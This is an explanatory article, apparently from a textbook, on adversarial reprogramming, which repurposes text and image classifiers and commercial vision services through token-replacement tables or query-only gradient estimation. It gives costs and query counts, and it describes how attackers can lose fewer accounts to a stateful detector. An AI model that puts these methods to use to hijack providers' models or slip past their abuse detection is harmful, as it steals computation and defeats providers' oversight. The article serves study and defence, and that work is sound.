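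The provider still receives the pictures, and a customer whose thousands of pictures all fall into the same ten of 1,000 classes would stand out. An attacker could spread the labels more widely by assigning a larger group of classes to each answer.

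## Reprogramming text classifiers by replacing tokens

The adversarial programs for images are patterns of numbers that the attacker adds to a picture. This doesn't work for text. A text classifier receives a list of token numbers, in which 57 might stand for "city" and 58 for "gold", and there is no token 57.3. A pattern added to the embeddings would match no actual token, so the attacker couldn't type it in. (People who run a model themselves can feed it altered embeddings directly, and this later became prompt tuning.)

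The vocabulary is another obstacle. An image classifier accepts any pixels, so an attacker can leave a handwritten digit intact and build the program around it. But a classifier trained on English film reviews has no tokens for Arabic words. If the attacker put an Arabic tweet between well-chosen English words, the classifier would treat nearly all of the tweet as unknown words. The attacker therefore has to replace every token with one in the classifier's vocabulary.

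In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) trained a program that makes these replacements. Their label mapping is a fixed list, so training changes only the replacements.

### A table of replacements

The simplest program would be a substitution cipher, which always replaces a given attacker token with the same victim token. Neekhara and colleagues expected this to be too limited. A machine translation network could instead read the attacker's whole text and write a new one for the victim model, but it would take at least as much computation to train and run as a new classifier for the attacker's task. They chose a program between these two, which picks each replacement based on the token and those closest to it in the text.

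Write V_T for the attacker's vocabulary, V_S for the victim model's vocabulary, and k for the number of neighbouring tokens the program looks at, including the one it is replacing. The adversarial program is a table θ with k × |V_T| × |V_S| adjustable numbers, where |V| is the number of tokens in a vocabulary. For the token at position i of the attacker's text t, the program computes

h_i = θ[0, t_{i+⌊k/2⌋}] + θ[1, t_{i+⌊k/2⌋−1}] + … + θ[k−1, t_{i+⌊k/2⌋−k+1}]

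π_i = softmax(h_i)

and then draws the replacement token s_i at random according to the probabilities π_i. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so with k = 5 the window runs from two tokens before position i to two tokens after it.

Suppose the attacker wants to sort surnames by language using a network trained to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. The attacker's tokens are letters and the victim model's tokens are words. To replace the "r" in "Murphy", the program looks up five rows of the table: those for "h" two places ahead, "p" one place ahead, "r" itself, "u" one place behind and "M" two places behind. Each row has 1,205 numbers, one for each word in the victim model's vocabulary. Adding the five rows gives every word a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

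Most surname letters therefore affect five replacement words, and each word depends on five letters. The letter "c" can get one replacement before "z", as in many Polish names, and another before "h". With k = 1, the program has to replace "c" with the same word, or draw from the same few words, in both cases. The victim model would then have to detect the combination itself, but its training on English questions didn't cover Polish spelling.

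Neekhara and colleagues tried several values of k on surnames and Arabic tweets, with three types of victim model. Accuracy was much worse with k = 1 than with larger windows. But larger windows need a larger table and more computation, and the researchers used k = 5 for all their other experiments.

### Getting a gradient through a choice of words

The attacker trains the table by minimizing the usual classification loss, but the step in which the program picks a word leaves no useful gradient to follow. A slight change to θ usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the loss doesn't change. Occasionally a slight change switches the choice to a different word, and the loss jumps.

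Neekhara and colleagues got around this with a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It starts from another way of drawing a word at random. For each word n in the victim model's vocabulary, the procedure draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise r_n = −log(−log u), and adds it to log π_n. It then picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with exactly the probability π_n, so the program behaves as before, but all the randomness now comes from the noise, which doesn't depend on θ. Only taking the highest total still blocks the gradient.

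Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax:

g_n = exp((log π_n + r_n) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + r_j) / τ)

The sum runs over all words j in the vocabulary. The result is a blend of words instead of a single word, with weights g_n that add up to 1, and the victim model receives the corresponding weighted average of word embeddings. A slight change in θ now changes the blend, and therefore the loss, slightly, so the attacker can compute the gradient back to the table.

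The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much the words are mixed. Suppose that there are only three words and their totals are 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights at different temperatures are:

| Temperature τ | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a temperature of 2, the victim model receives a mixture of words that no real text could produce, and a program that works well on such mixtures might fail when it has to output real words. At 0.1, the mixture is almost a single word, but the gradient becomes erratic because the choice is nearly all-or-nothing again. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off between samples that resemble real choices and gradients that vary little between draws. They start with a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping above zero.

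According to the supplement to *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, the temperature started at 2 and fell steadily to between 0.1 and 0.5 over the first 5 to 15 passes through the training data. Training lasted 500 passes, so nearly all of it used blends dominated by one word. For the surnames, the 500 passes amounted to about 1.8 million examples, far fewer than the 24 million images that Elsayed and colleagues used to make Inception V3 read digits.

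### Accuracy with access to the weights

Neekhara and colleagues attacked three types of network. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, which it uses at the end to choose a class. A Bi-LSTM reads the text in both directions. The third type is a convolutional network (CNN) with filters that cover three, four or five neighbouring tokens.

They trained these networks on three original tasks: sorting questions into six types, sorting surnames into 18 languages, and deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker's tasks were sorting surnames from five languages, sorting questions into the six types, and judging whether Arabic tweets were positive or negative. The film review classifiers have only two classes, so they could be reprogrammed only for the tweet task.

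The table gives percentage accuracy on test examples, along with the number of entries in θ, which follows from the vocabulary sizes.

| Attacker's task | Original task | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN | Entries in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | Questions | 97.03 | 99.66 | 99.22 | 397,650 |
| Questions | Surnames, 18 languages | 95.23 | 97.15 | 97.61 | 542,250 |
| Arabic tweets | Questions | 87.50 | 83.50 | 87.25 | 5,753,875 |
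| Arabic tweets | Surnames, 18 languages | 84.75 | 84.25 | 86.50 | 429,750 |
| Arabic tweets | Film reviews | 88.25 | 86.75 | 87.00 | 47,750,000 |

The attack worked in all 15 combinations, with accuracies between 83.5% and 99.7%. A network that reads letters could classify questions made of words, and one that reads words could classify names made of letters. Programs trained using only the labels that the victim model returned were less accurate every time.

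The results on the tweets don't show that reprogramming works better when the original task is related to the new one. Film reviews are the most closely related, since both tasks are about positive and negative opinions. Among the LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs, the classifiers trained on film reviews were the most accurate on the tweets, but only by 0.75 and 2.5 points. Among the CNNs, the one trained on questions was slightly ahead of the one trained on reviews. The test set has only 400 tweets, so an accuracy of 87% could easily be 3 points off in either direction.

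### What happens to a surname

Neekhara and colleagues print ten surnames along with the words that replaced them when the victim model was a CNN trained on questions. "Murphy", which the dataset lists as Scottish, became:

"world live exp city What university All is off"

The CNN classified this as a question about a location, which the attacker's list maps to "Scottish". There are nine words for six letters because the program also replaces some of the blank positions after the name. All ten examples end in "off", so that word can't distinguish the languages. The words "world", "live", "city" and "university" lead the CNN to its answer. The program converts the spelling of the name into words that the CNN associates with places, whether or not they form a grammatical sentence.

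Neekhara and colleagues take such examples as evidence that the program exploits what the victim model learned in its original training. Names that should come out as Portuguese, for instance, tend to contain "Who", a strong sign that a question is about a person. This seems right, but other examples show that some of what the victim model learned was an accident. The Korean surname "Hong" became:

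"sport cremat substance university is off"

The CNN classified this as a question about an entity, the class that stands for "Korean". "Cremat" is the code for questions about "inventions, books and other creative pieces" in *TREC QC*, a published copy of the question data.

Each question in the original file has a two-part label. "What films featured the character Popeye Doyle?" is labeled "ENTY:cremat", where "ENTY" is one of the six types and "cremat" is one of 50 finer categories. The data-loading code that Neekhara and colleagues released, *datasets.py*, splits each line at the colon and treats everything after it as the question. The finer category therefore stays in the text as its first word, and for most categories that word reveals the question's type. "Exp" in the Murphy example is another of these codes, and "city" is both a code and an ordinary word.

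The victim model learned to rely on these codes, and the program exploited them. This shows that a program can use whatever features the victim model has, including ones its owners put there by mistake. The codes also weaken the results in the second row of the table, where the attacker's task was sorting questions. Each question began with its code, so the program mainly had to turn a few dozen code words into letters that the surname network would put in the right class.

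### Repeated surnames and the choice of program

The surname results are probably too high as well. The names come from Robertson (2017), a programming tutorial in *NLP From Scratch* with 20,074 names in 18 languages. Neekhara and colleagues report 143,786 examples for the same 18 languages, 7.16 times as many, and the average name in their data has 7.1 letters. Most likely, the loading code stored each name once for every letter in it.

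If so, the five-language version contains only about 700 different names, repeated to make 4,541 examples. The code shuffles the examples before setting aside a fifth of them for testing, so nearly every test name would also have appeared in training. A table with 397,650 entries has more than 500 for each different name, which would make the names easy to memorize. The direct classifiers' accuracy of about 98% on 18 languages also fits this suspicion. By contrast, Robertson finds that a simple network often mistakes Korean names for Chinese ones and does very poorly on English names.

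The tweets have neither of these problems, but a smaller one may affect all the tasks. According to the supplement, the researchers tested the version of each program that had the highest accuracy on validation examples, which are meant to be separate from the test examples. But the 1,600 training tweets and 400 test tweets make up the entire collection of 2,000, and the loading code divides the data into only two parts. If the researchers used the same 400 tweets to pick the best version and to measure its accuracy, the reported figures are partly due to luck.

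### How cheap the program is

An attacker benefits from reprogramming only if running the program takes less computation than running a classifier of their own. Neekhara and colleagues argue that it does, because the program can be a lookup table that maps each group of five tokens to one replacement, so the time to transform a text is proportional to its length. This assumes that the attacker always takes the most likely replacement instead of drawing one at random, so that the same five tokens always give the same result.

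A complete lookup table of this kind would be enormous. The surnames from five languages contain 66 different characters, which makes 66⁵, or about 1.25 billion, possible groups of five. The Arabic tweets have a vocabulary of 955 words, which makes nearly 800 trillion. In practice, the attacker would store θ and add up the rows for each group when it comes up, perhaps saving the results for groups that occur often.

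The time is still proportional to the length of the text, but the work per token depends on the size of the victim model's vocabulary. On the question classifier, the program combines 5 × 1,205 = 6,025 numbers for each letter of a surname. On the film review classifier, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it combines 50,000 numbers for each word of a tweet. The CNN that Neekhara and colleagues trained directly on the tweets needs about 120,000 multiplications per word in its filters. The program needs about a twentieth of the computation of such a CNN when the victim model has a small vocabulary, but a third to a half when the vocabulary is large.

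The size of the program is harder to justify. The 47.75 million entries for the film review classifier would take up about 190 megabytes at the usual precision, and the attacker has only 1,600 tweets, or about 15,500 words, to train them on. By comparison, the program for Inception V3 has about 266,000 values. The table grows with the product of the two vocabulary sizes, so it would quickly become impractical for a modern language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more.

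The follow-up paper *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports running times for a related program that replaces each token with a small image patch. On texts of 500 tokens, this program was significantly faster than a Bi-LSTM or a CNN on both CPUs and GPUs. This supports the general idea that replacing tokens takes little compute, although the timings don't apply directly to a program that has to score thousands of words at every position.

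### Comparison with a small classifier

The program is itself a small neural network, a single convolutional layer with filters five tokens wide and one output for each word in the victim model's vocabulary. It could be doing most of the classification on its own. For example, it might identify the language suggested by each group of letters in a surname, leaving the victim model to do little more than count which language comes up most often.

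To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer CNN with filters of the same width directly on each task. This CNN averages its outputs over all positions in the text and uses the averages to choose a class. The table compares its percentage accuracy with the ranges for the reprogrammed networks and for full LSTM, Bi-LSTM and CNN classifiers trained directly on the attacker's tasks.

| Attacker's task | One-layer CNN | Reprogrammed networks | Full classifiers trained directly |
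|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 71.51 | 97.03–99.66 | 99.77–99.88 |
| Questions | 83.77 | 95.23–97.61 | 96.70–98.25 |
| Arabic tweets | 74.75 | 83.50–88.25 | 87.25–88.75 |

Every reprogrammed network beat the one-layer CNN, by 9 to 28 points. Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the program uses the victim model's learned features. The tweet comparison is the most trustworthy, given the problems with the other two datasets, and there the advantage is 9 to 13.5 points. The victim model clearly contributes something, but comparing it with the one-layer CNN doesn't isolate the effect of its original training, because even an untrained network would give the program extra layers to work with. The paper's experiments with untrained victim models test the effect of training more directly.

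A full classifier trained directly on the attacker's task was more accurate than the reprogrammed network of the same type in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, both LSTMs sorting tweets, the reprogrammed network was ahead by 0.25 and 1 percentage points, or one and four tweets out of 400.

These full classifiers were small. The CNN trained directly on the tweets has roughly 216,000 weights and reached 88.0% accuracy. The reprogrammed film review CNN reached 87.0%, using a program with about 220 times as many entries as the small CNN has weights. The attacker also needed labelled tweets, a copy of the victim model's weights, and enough computing power to run the victim model forwards and backwards for 500 passes through the data. Anyone with those resources could have trained the small CNN instead. Reprogramming would save resources only if the victim model were too large for the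 attacker to train or run, and none of these networks was that large.

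## Reprogramming a model through queries alone

An attacker with only black-box access can't compute gradients through the victim model, but can still query it to see whether a change to the program makes the answers better or worse. Two established methods use the results to train the program. REINFORCE needs only the returned label and works for programs that choose words, while zeroth-order optimization needs scores and works for programs made of pixels.

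### Learning from right and wrong labels

Neekhara and colleagues trained their table of replacements, θ, without the weights by using REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The table acts as the policy, which gives each possible action a probability, and an action is a whole sequence of replacement words. The reward r is +1 if the victim model returns the label that stands for the correct answer, and −1 for any other label. The attacker has to know the vocabulary but doesn't need scores or embeddings.

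The aim is to maximize J, the average reward over the program's random draws. A change to θ doesn't alter the reward for a particular sequence, only how often the program draws that sequence. The gradient is therefore

∇J = E[ r · Σᵢ ∇ log π(sᵢ) ]

where π(sᵢ) is the probability of the word drawn at position i, and E means the average over draws. The victim model appears only in r, so nothing has to pass backwards through it. The attacker estimates the average by drawing sequences for a batch of texts and querying the model with each one.

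Suppose the program has three candidate words for a position, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and draws the second. If the victim model's label is right, the update changes the three scores in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, which makes the second word more likely next time. If the label is wrong, the signs reverse.

The method's weakness is that all the words in a sequence share one reward. If nine replacements lead to a wrong label, the update makes all nine less likely, including any that pushed the model towards the right label. It takes many more draws to separate the useful words from the others. A large vocabulary makes this harder, so for the film review classifiers, the researchers let the program choose only from the 1,000 most frequent of the 10,000 words.

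The table gives the percentage accuracy of the programs trained from labels alone. The number in brackets is the lead, in percentage points, of the program trained with access to the weights.

| Attacker's task | Original task | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | Questions | 80.96 (16.1) | 93.51 (6.2) | 88.90 (10.3) |
| Questions | Surnames, 18 languages | 68.56 (26.7) | 94.96 (2.2) | 71.03 (26.6) |
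| Arabic tweets | Questions | 73.50 (14.0) | 81.75 (1.8) | 82.25 (5.0) |
| Arabic tweets | Surnames, 18 languages | 83.00 (1.8) | 78.75 (5.5) | 80.75 (5.8) |
| Arabic tweets | Film reviews | 80.75 (7.5) | 83.25 (3.5) | 84.00 (3.0) |

Training from labels alone lost 9 points on average, but the loss varied a lot. In the second row, the Bi-LSTM lost 2 points and the other two networks lost 27, although the attacker's task and training data were the same. That looks more like unreliable training than a limit on what can be learned from labels. Neekhara and colleagues report that REINFORCE worked only after careful tuning of its settings, and they suggest trying more advanced reinforcement learning methods. A real attacker would need many queries for this tuning, because each setting they try requires its own set.

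Three of the 15 programs also did worse than the small one-layer CNN that the researchers trained directly on the same task, so in those cases the attacker would have been better off without the victim model.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Tsai and colleagues wanted to train the same kind of frame that Elsayed and colleagues put around a picture, with its trainable values W, but on models that return only a score for each class. They call their method black-box adversarial reprogramming, or BAR. The attacker can still calculate the loss L(W) from the scores, so they can nudge W in a random direction and see how much the loss changes. The estimate from one direction is

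g_j = b · [L(W + βU_j) − L(W)] / β · U_j

U_j is a random direction of length 1, β is the size of the nudge (0.01 in the experiments), and b is set to the number of values in W. The attacker averages the estimates from q directions to get ḡ, and then updates the program as usual:

W ← W − α · ḡ

where α is the step size.

A program with only two values shows why b is needed. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4), so the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first value and by 4 for each unit of the second. A nudge in the direction (1, 0) gives a slope of 3, and multiplying the direction by this slope and by b = 2 gives (6, 0). A nudge in the direction (0, 1) gives (0, 8) in the same way. The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the true gradient. Without b, the average would be half that size, because each nudge measures only one part of the gradient.

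Real programs have far more values than the number of directions an attacker can practically test. The frame around a 200-pixel square in a 299-pixel picture has 148,203 values, and Tsai and colleagues used between 25 and 65 directions in their main experiments. With 25, the estimate would typically point about 89 degrees away from the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would carry no information. Training can still make progress because the errors are random and tend to cancel out over many small steps, while the small correct part adds up.

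For each picture, the attacker makes one query with the current program and one for each of q directions, or q + 1 in total. Tsai and colleagues used 20 pictures per update, so an update takes 20 × 26 = 520 queries with 25 directions and 1,320 with 65. Elsayed and colleagues used 60,000 updates of 400 pictures each to make Inception V3 classify digits. With 25 directions per picture, that would take 624 million queries.

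### Three medical tasks

Tsai and colleagues tested the method on medical pictures, which are often scarce because experts have to label them. The autism task used maps of correlations between activity in different brain regions, from 503 people with autism and 531 without. The eye disease task used 5,400 photographs of retinas, and the skin lesion task used about 8,600 pictures. The victim models were ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they also trained the same networks from scratch, fine-tuned them, and reprogrammed them with access to the weights. The table gives percentage accuracy.

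| Task | Network | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed by queries | Reprogrammed with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet 50 | 51.55 | 52.88 | 70.33 | 72.99 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.20 | 52.10 | 70.10 | 72.30 |
| Eye disease | ResNet 50 | 73.44 | 76.63 | 79.33 | 80.48 |
| Eye disease | Inception V3 | 72.10 | 74.20 | 74.33 | 76.42 |
| Eye disease | DenseNet 121 | 67.22 | 71.29 | 72.33 | 75.22 |
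| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | 72.10 | 76.90 | 81.71 | 82.05 |
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.91 | 68.63 | 80.20 | 82.01 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet 121 | 70.22 | 68.88 | 78.33 | 80.76 |

In every case, query-only programs scored less than 3 points below programs trained with access to the weights. The gap was small partly because the query-only programs used the focal loss, which improved their scores by 3 to 5 points over the ordinary loss. The focal loss gives more weight to pictures that the model classifies with low confidence.

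Reprogramming by queries also beat fine-tuning in all eight rows, but the fine-tuned networks were probably a weak baseline. On the autism task they did little better than guessing, while two earlier methods designed for these data scored 65.4% and 69.4%, the latter within a percentage point of the reprogrammed networks. On skin lesions, two of the three fine-tuned networks did worse than the same networks trained from scratch, which suggests that better fine-tuning was possible. The researchers also didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures.

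About 70% of the original skin lesion pictures belong to one of the seven classes. The researchers balanced the training pictures, but if the test pictures kept the original proportions, a model could score about 70% by always choosing that class. In that case, 70% is a better baseline for these scores than the one in seven expected from guessing.

### What the commercial services cost

Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed commercial services from Clarifai and Microsoft. The table gives the most accurate run for each pairing of model and task.

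| Service and original task | Attacker's task | Directions (q) | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, pictures unsuitable for work | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Eye disease | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

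The paper's text gives 69.15% for the Microsoft model. The paper's headline price of under $24 applies to each autism run separately, and the eye disease run cost more. The researchers had trained the Microsoft model themselves by uploading traffic sign pictures to a service that builds classifiers for its customers, so they weren't attacking someone else's model, though they couldn't see its weights.

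Using more directions improved accuracy, especially on the Microsoft model, where it rose from 48.15% with one direction to 62.34% with five. On Clarifai, going from 15 directions to 25 added about 2 points on the autism task, or about two of the 104 test pictures.

The runs were very short. The Microsoft run used 930 training pictures, and 930 × 11 = 10,230, so the program saw each picture once and received about 46 updates. The Clarifai totals also come to about one pass or less. The prices therefore cover one brief training run and no prior tuning, and every picture classified afterwards needs another paid query. Accuracy was also modest. The eye disease program on Clarifai scored slightly lower than a ResNet 50 trained from scratch, although the ResNet had twice as many training pictures.

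### Fewer values to estimate

*BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) uses both a smaller program and a better estimator. It aims to adapt models for ordinary use, and the added pattern is called a visual prompt. A small network, the Coordinator, produces a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and differs for each one. Most of this network is a publicly available image model that stays frozen, so only about 9,000 values need training, compared with 69,000 in an earlier visual prompt that used a fixed frame. The same rule produces every pattern, so the method still counts as one learned transformation.

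They found that the estimator used by Tsai and colleagues was inaccurate in practice, because it measures the loss on only one side of the current program. Theirs nudges all the trainable values φ at once, in opposite directions:

ĝ = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ⁻¹

Δ is a list of random numbers, for example +1 or −1 for each value, Δ⁻¹ contains their reciprocals, and c is the size of the nudge. Suppose the loss is x² and the program's only value is x = 1, where the true slope is 2. With a nudge of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (1.21 − 1) / 0.1 = 2.1. The two-sided estimate is (1.21 − 0.81) / 0.2 = 2, because the error from the loss's curvature cancels out.

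This takes two queries per picture, however many values there are, so a batch of 20 pictures needs 40 queries instead of 520. An estimate from a single random direction is very noisy, so Oh and colleagues combine it with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They estimate the gradient at the point where momentum would move the program, so the new estimate can correct a step in the wrong direction.

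An attacker can also search without estimating gradients. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of alterations to a picture and keeps the ones that work best. Using only queries, they made a digit classifier recognise a letter and made a filter for indecent pictures sort faces by demographic group.

### Querying the service once per picture

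Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, argue that repeated querying is a poor way to adapt a commercial model. Their alternative, AReS, sends each training picture to the service once and records the probabilities it returns. It then trains a single new layer on top of a frozen public image model, which the user runs locally, to reproduce those probabilities. They call this step priming. The user then reprograms the primed model with ordinary gradients, without querying the service again.

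They compared the methods on ten image tasks in two settings. In the first, the service was CLIP, which can classify pictures given only the names of the classes, and the user had 16 labelled pictures per class. In the second, the service was an ImageNet classifier, and the user had each task's full training set. The table gives the average accuracy across the ten tasks and the total number of queries, including those for the test pictures.

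| Method | CLIP: accuracy (%) | CLIP: queries | ImageNet classifier: accuracy (%) | ImageNet classifier: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2 | 0.12 million | – | – |
| Tsai and colleagues | 61.4 | 613 million | 20.4 | 1,724 million |
| Oh and colleagues | 62.9 | 754 million | 34.8 | 2,586 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65.4 | 0.02 million | 50.4 | 0.2 million |
| Reprogramming the local model without priming | 38.2 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 |
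| Reprogramming the service's model with its weights | 74.4 | 17 million | 56.8 | 43 million |

These results are much less favourable to query-only reprogramming than those from 2020. On the ImageNet classifier, the method of Tsai and colleagues came 36 points behind reprogramming with access to the weights, so the small gap on the medical tasks doesn't hold in general. At Clarifai's 2020 price of roughly a dollar per thousand queries, the 613 million queries for CLIP would cost about $600,000. Reprogramming the local model instead takes no queries and gets 45.3% in the ImageNet setting, more than either query-only method.

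Zhang and colleagues also tried paid services on a task with ten kinds of satellite picture, using 160 pictures for training and 8,100 for testing. Clarifai's model can't sort pictures by class names, so it has no score without adaptation.

| Method | GPT-4o: accuracy (%) | GPT-4o: cost | Clarifai: accuracy (%) | Clarifai: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 59.4 | $14.60 | – | – |
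| Tsai and colleagues | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 |
| Oh and colleagues | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 |

The two query-only methods achieved almost nothing on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both pictures and text. The paper's explanation is that the model is robust to the added patterns. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the pattern in its answer but still identified the flower.

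There are two other possible explanations. GPT-4o doesn't return class probabilities by default, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. If a small nudge leaves these scores unchanged, the estimated gradient is zero. The training budgets were also small, at about 32,000 and 48,000 queries, judging by the prices. But a larger budget alone is unlikely to have been enough. On LLaVA, an open model that also takes pictures and text, the same methods used about one million and ten million queries, and both still scored below the unadapted model.

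The 28-point gain from AReS on GPT-4o comes more from the local model than from the service. On the same satellite task, training only the local model, with a frame and a new final layer, reached 80.1%. Priming with CLIP raised this to 85.7%, so CLIP's answers added less than 6 points. When the service returned only its top label, without a score, AReS reached 70.7%, which is worse than training the local model without the service.

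AReS did poorly on tasks that were hard for the local model. On 101 kinds of food, it scored 68.8%, while CLIP scored 85.9% without any adaptation. On car models, AReS scored 43.2% and CLIP scored 65.2%. AReS also needs a reasonable number of examples. With only four pictures per class on the satellite task, BlackVIP scored 3 points higher.

If someone uses AReS without permission, it is also a different kind of attack from the one in 2018. The service supplies some information once, and the user's own computer does all the later work. This is closer to copying part of the model's knowledge than to getting free computation from it.

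### Watching for similar queries

A single query from a reprogramming attack may look harmless, but the method of Tsai and colleagues sends the same picture dozens of times with slightly different frames. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts a defence that looks for this repetition. The defence is stateful, meaning that it stores each account's earlier queries instead of checking every picture on its own.

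A small network converts each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network to give similar lists to ImageNet pictures from the same class and dissimilar lists to those from different classes. The detector finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one. If their average distance from the new query is below a threshold, the provider blocks the account. The researchers set the threshold so the detector would flag about 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures sent in random order.

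They tested this on AlexNet and ResNet 50, using the eye disease and skin lesion tasks. After each detection they cleared the memory, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The detector made 83% to 97% of the detections it could have made, enough to block the attacker about every 50 to 60 queries. The attacker could still finish the program, but would need about 800 to 2,300 accounts.

An attacker can lose fewer accounts by first training a program on their own model and then using the service only to adjust it. In the tests, this reduced the number of blocked accounts by roughly 80% to 90% with similar accuracy. The attacker would still lose dozens or hundreds of accounts, and would need a suitable model and the computing power to train the program on it.

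The true number of accounts may be higher. The query totals in the experiments match one pass over the 780 or 2,400 test pictures, but the paper describes training as ten passes over a larger training set, which would take well over a million queries.

Other gaps in the evidence favour the attacker. Zheng and colleagues didn't test anyone who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, and they assumed the provider could store every query indefinitely. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from varied photographs. An honest customer who sends thousands of retina scans, or frames from one fixed camera, might look much like an attacker. A provider could tolerate more similar queries, but an attacker could then send more before losing an account.

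The detector also depends on repeated near-copies, which priming doesn't produce. AReS sends each training picture once, without a frame, so the attacker would look to the provider like an ordinary customer with a few hundred or a few thousand pictures to classify.

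## Why a fixed pattern can change what a network computes

Training can find an adversarial program only if a working one exists, and it isn't obvious that one should. The pattern is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the digit in the middle. Yet the victim model's output must depend on that digit, according to a rule its owners never trained it to follow.

### What a linear model rules out

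Elsayed and colleagues show that the attack can't work on a purely linear model. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, some of which are the attacker's data x and the rest the program θ. The output is

v_x · x + v_θ · θ

where v_x and v_θ are the frozen weights on the two parts. The program affects only the second term, which is the same number for every x. The attacker can raise or lower all the outputs together, which favours one class over another, but the weights on x stay as they were. If the model's score depends on how much ink a digit contains, the attacker can change the amount of ink at which the answer switches. They can't make the score depend on the digit's shape.

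An adversarial program has to change how the network responds to the input x, so the program and x must interact nonlinearly inside the network. Ordinary adversarial examples don't need this interaction, because they only have to push the output towards a wrong class. The one-step recipe for making them treats the network as if it were linear and still produces wrong answers.

### A network that switches function

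Most modern image networks contain such interactions because of the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU neurons are enough to show the effect:

f(x, p) = ReLU(x + 10p) − ReLU(x − 10p) − 10p

The attacker's input x is a number between −1 and 1, and p is the program. When p = 1, the first neuron receives a number between 9 and 11 and passes it on. The second receives a number between −11 and −9 and returns 0. The output is (x + 10) − 0 − 10 = x. When p = −1, the first neuron returns 0 and the second passes on x + 10, so the output is 0 − (x + 10) + 10 = −x.

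For x = 0.3, the network returns 0.3 with one program and −0.3 with the other. If its owners use it to tell positive numbers from negative ones, the attacker can reverse every answer by setting p to −1, without knowing the sign of any input. The weights are the same in both cases, but the program determines which neuron is active and therefore whether the output rises or falls with x.

In an image classifier, signals from the frame and the digit combine mostly in the later layers. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so it rarely covers part of both, but a unit deeper in the network receives signals from a large part of the picture.

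*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, by Englert and Lazić, uses the same kind of switch in a proof about a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and random weights. The attacker's task has two classes, and some neurons push the output towards the correct class on average while the others push it the wrong way. Englert and Lazić construct a program that adds nothing to the input of each helpful neuron and a fixed negative number to the input of each unhelpful one, which reduces the unhelpful neurons' contribution. Finding this program means solving one equation per neuron with one unknown per input value, so the proof requires the network to have no more neurons than input values.

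They also prove that training can remove this option. On two-class data that are especially easy to separate, long training leaves the active neurons pointing in only two directions, one for all the neurons that raise the score and one for all those that lower it. Whatever the program, moving an input along the first direction can then never make the neurons that respond to it lower the score. The toy network, by contrast, can reverse its answers because both of its neurons respond to x in the same way but have opposite effects on the output.

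### A first-order account

These examples show that a program can exist, but an attacker would also like to know which real networks have one. Zheng and colleagues approached this by approximating the loss with a straight line. Write δ for the program, with every value between −1 and 1, and L(δ) for the average loss over the attacker's training pictures. For small changes,

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g

where g is the average of the pictures' gradients g_i, with zeros wherever the digit goes. L(0) is the loss with a blank frame.

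Each pixel value contributes δ_j g_j to the sum, and the attacker can set it independently of the others. The smallest possible contribution is −|g_j|, which they get by setting δ_j to −1 if g_j is positive and to +1 if it is negative. The best program and the resulting loss are therefore

δ* = −sign(g)

L(δ*) ≈ L(0) − ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This is the one-step targeted attack again, except that the gradient is an average over many pictures.

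Averaging matters because the same change to a pixel can lower the loss on one picture and raise it on another. Suppose the gradients for two pixels are (−3, −3) on one picture and (−1, 3) on another. Brightening the first pixel lowers both losses, but brightening the second lowers one loss by as much as it raises the other. The average gradient is (−2, 0), so if each pixel can change by at most 1, the best program lowers the average loss by 2. With a separate pattern for each picture, the losses would fall by 6 and 4, or 5 on average.

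Zheng and colleagues measure this with the gradient alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖g_i‖₁

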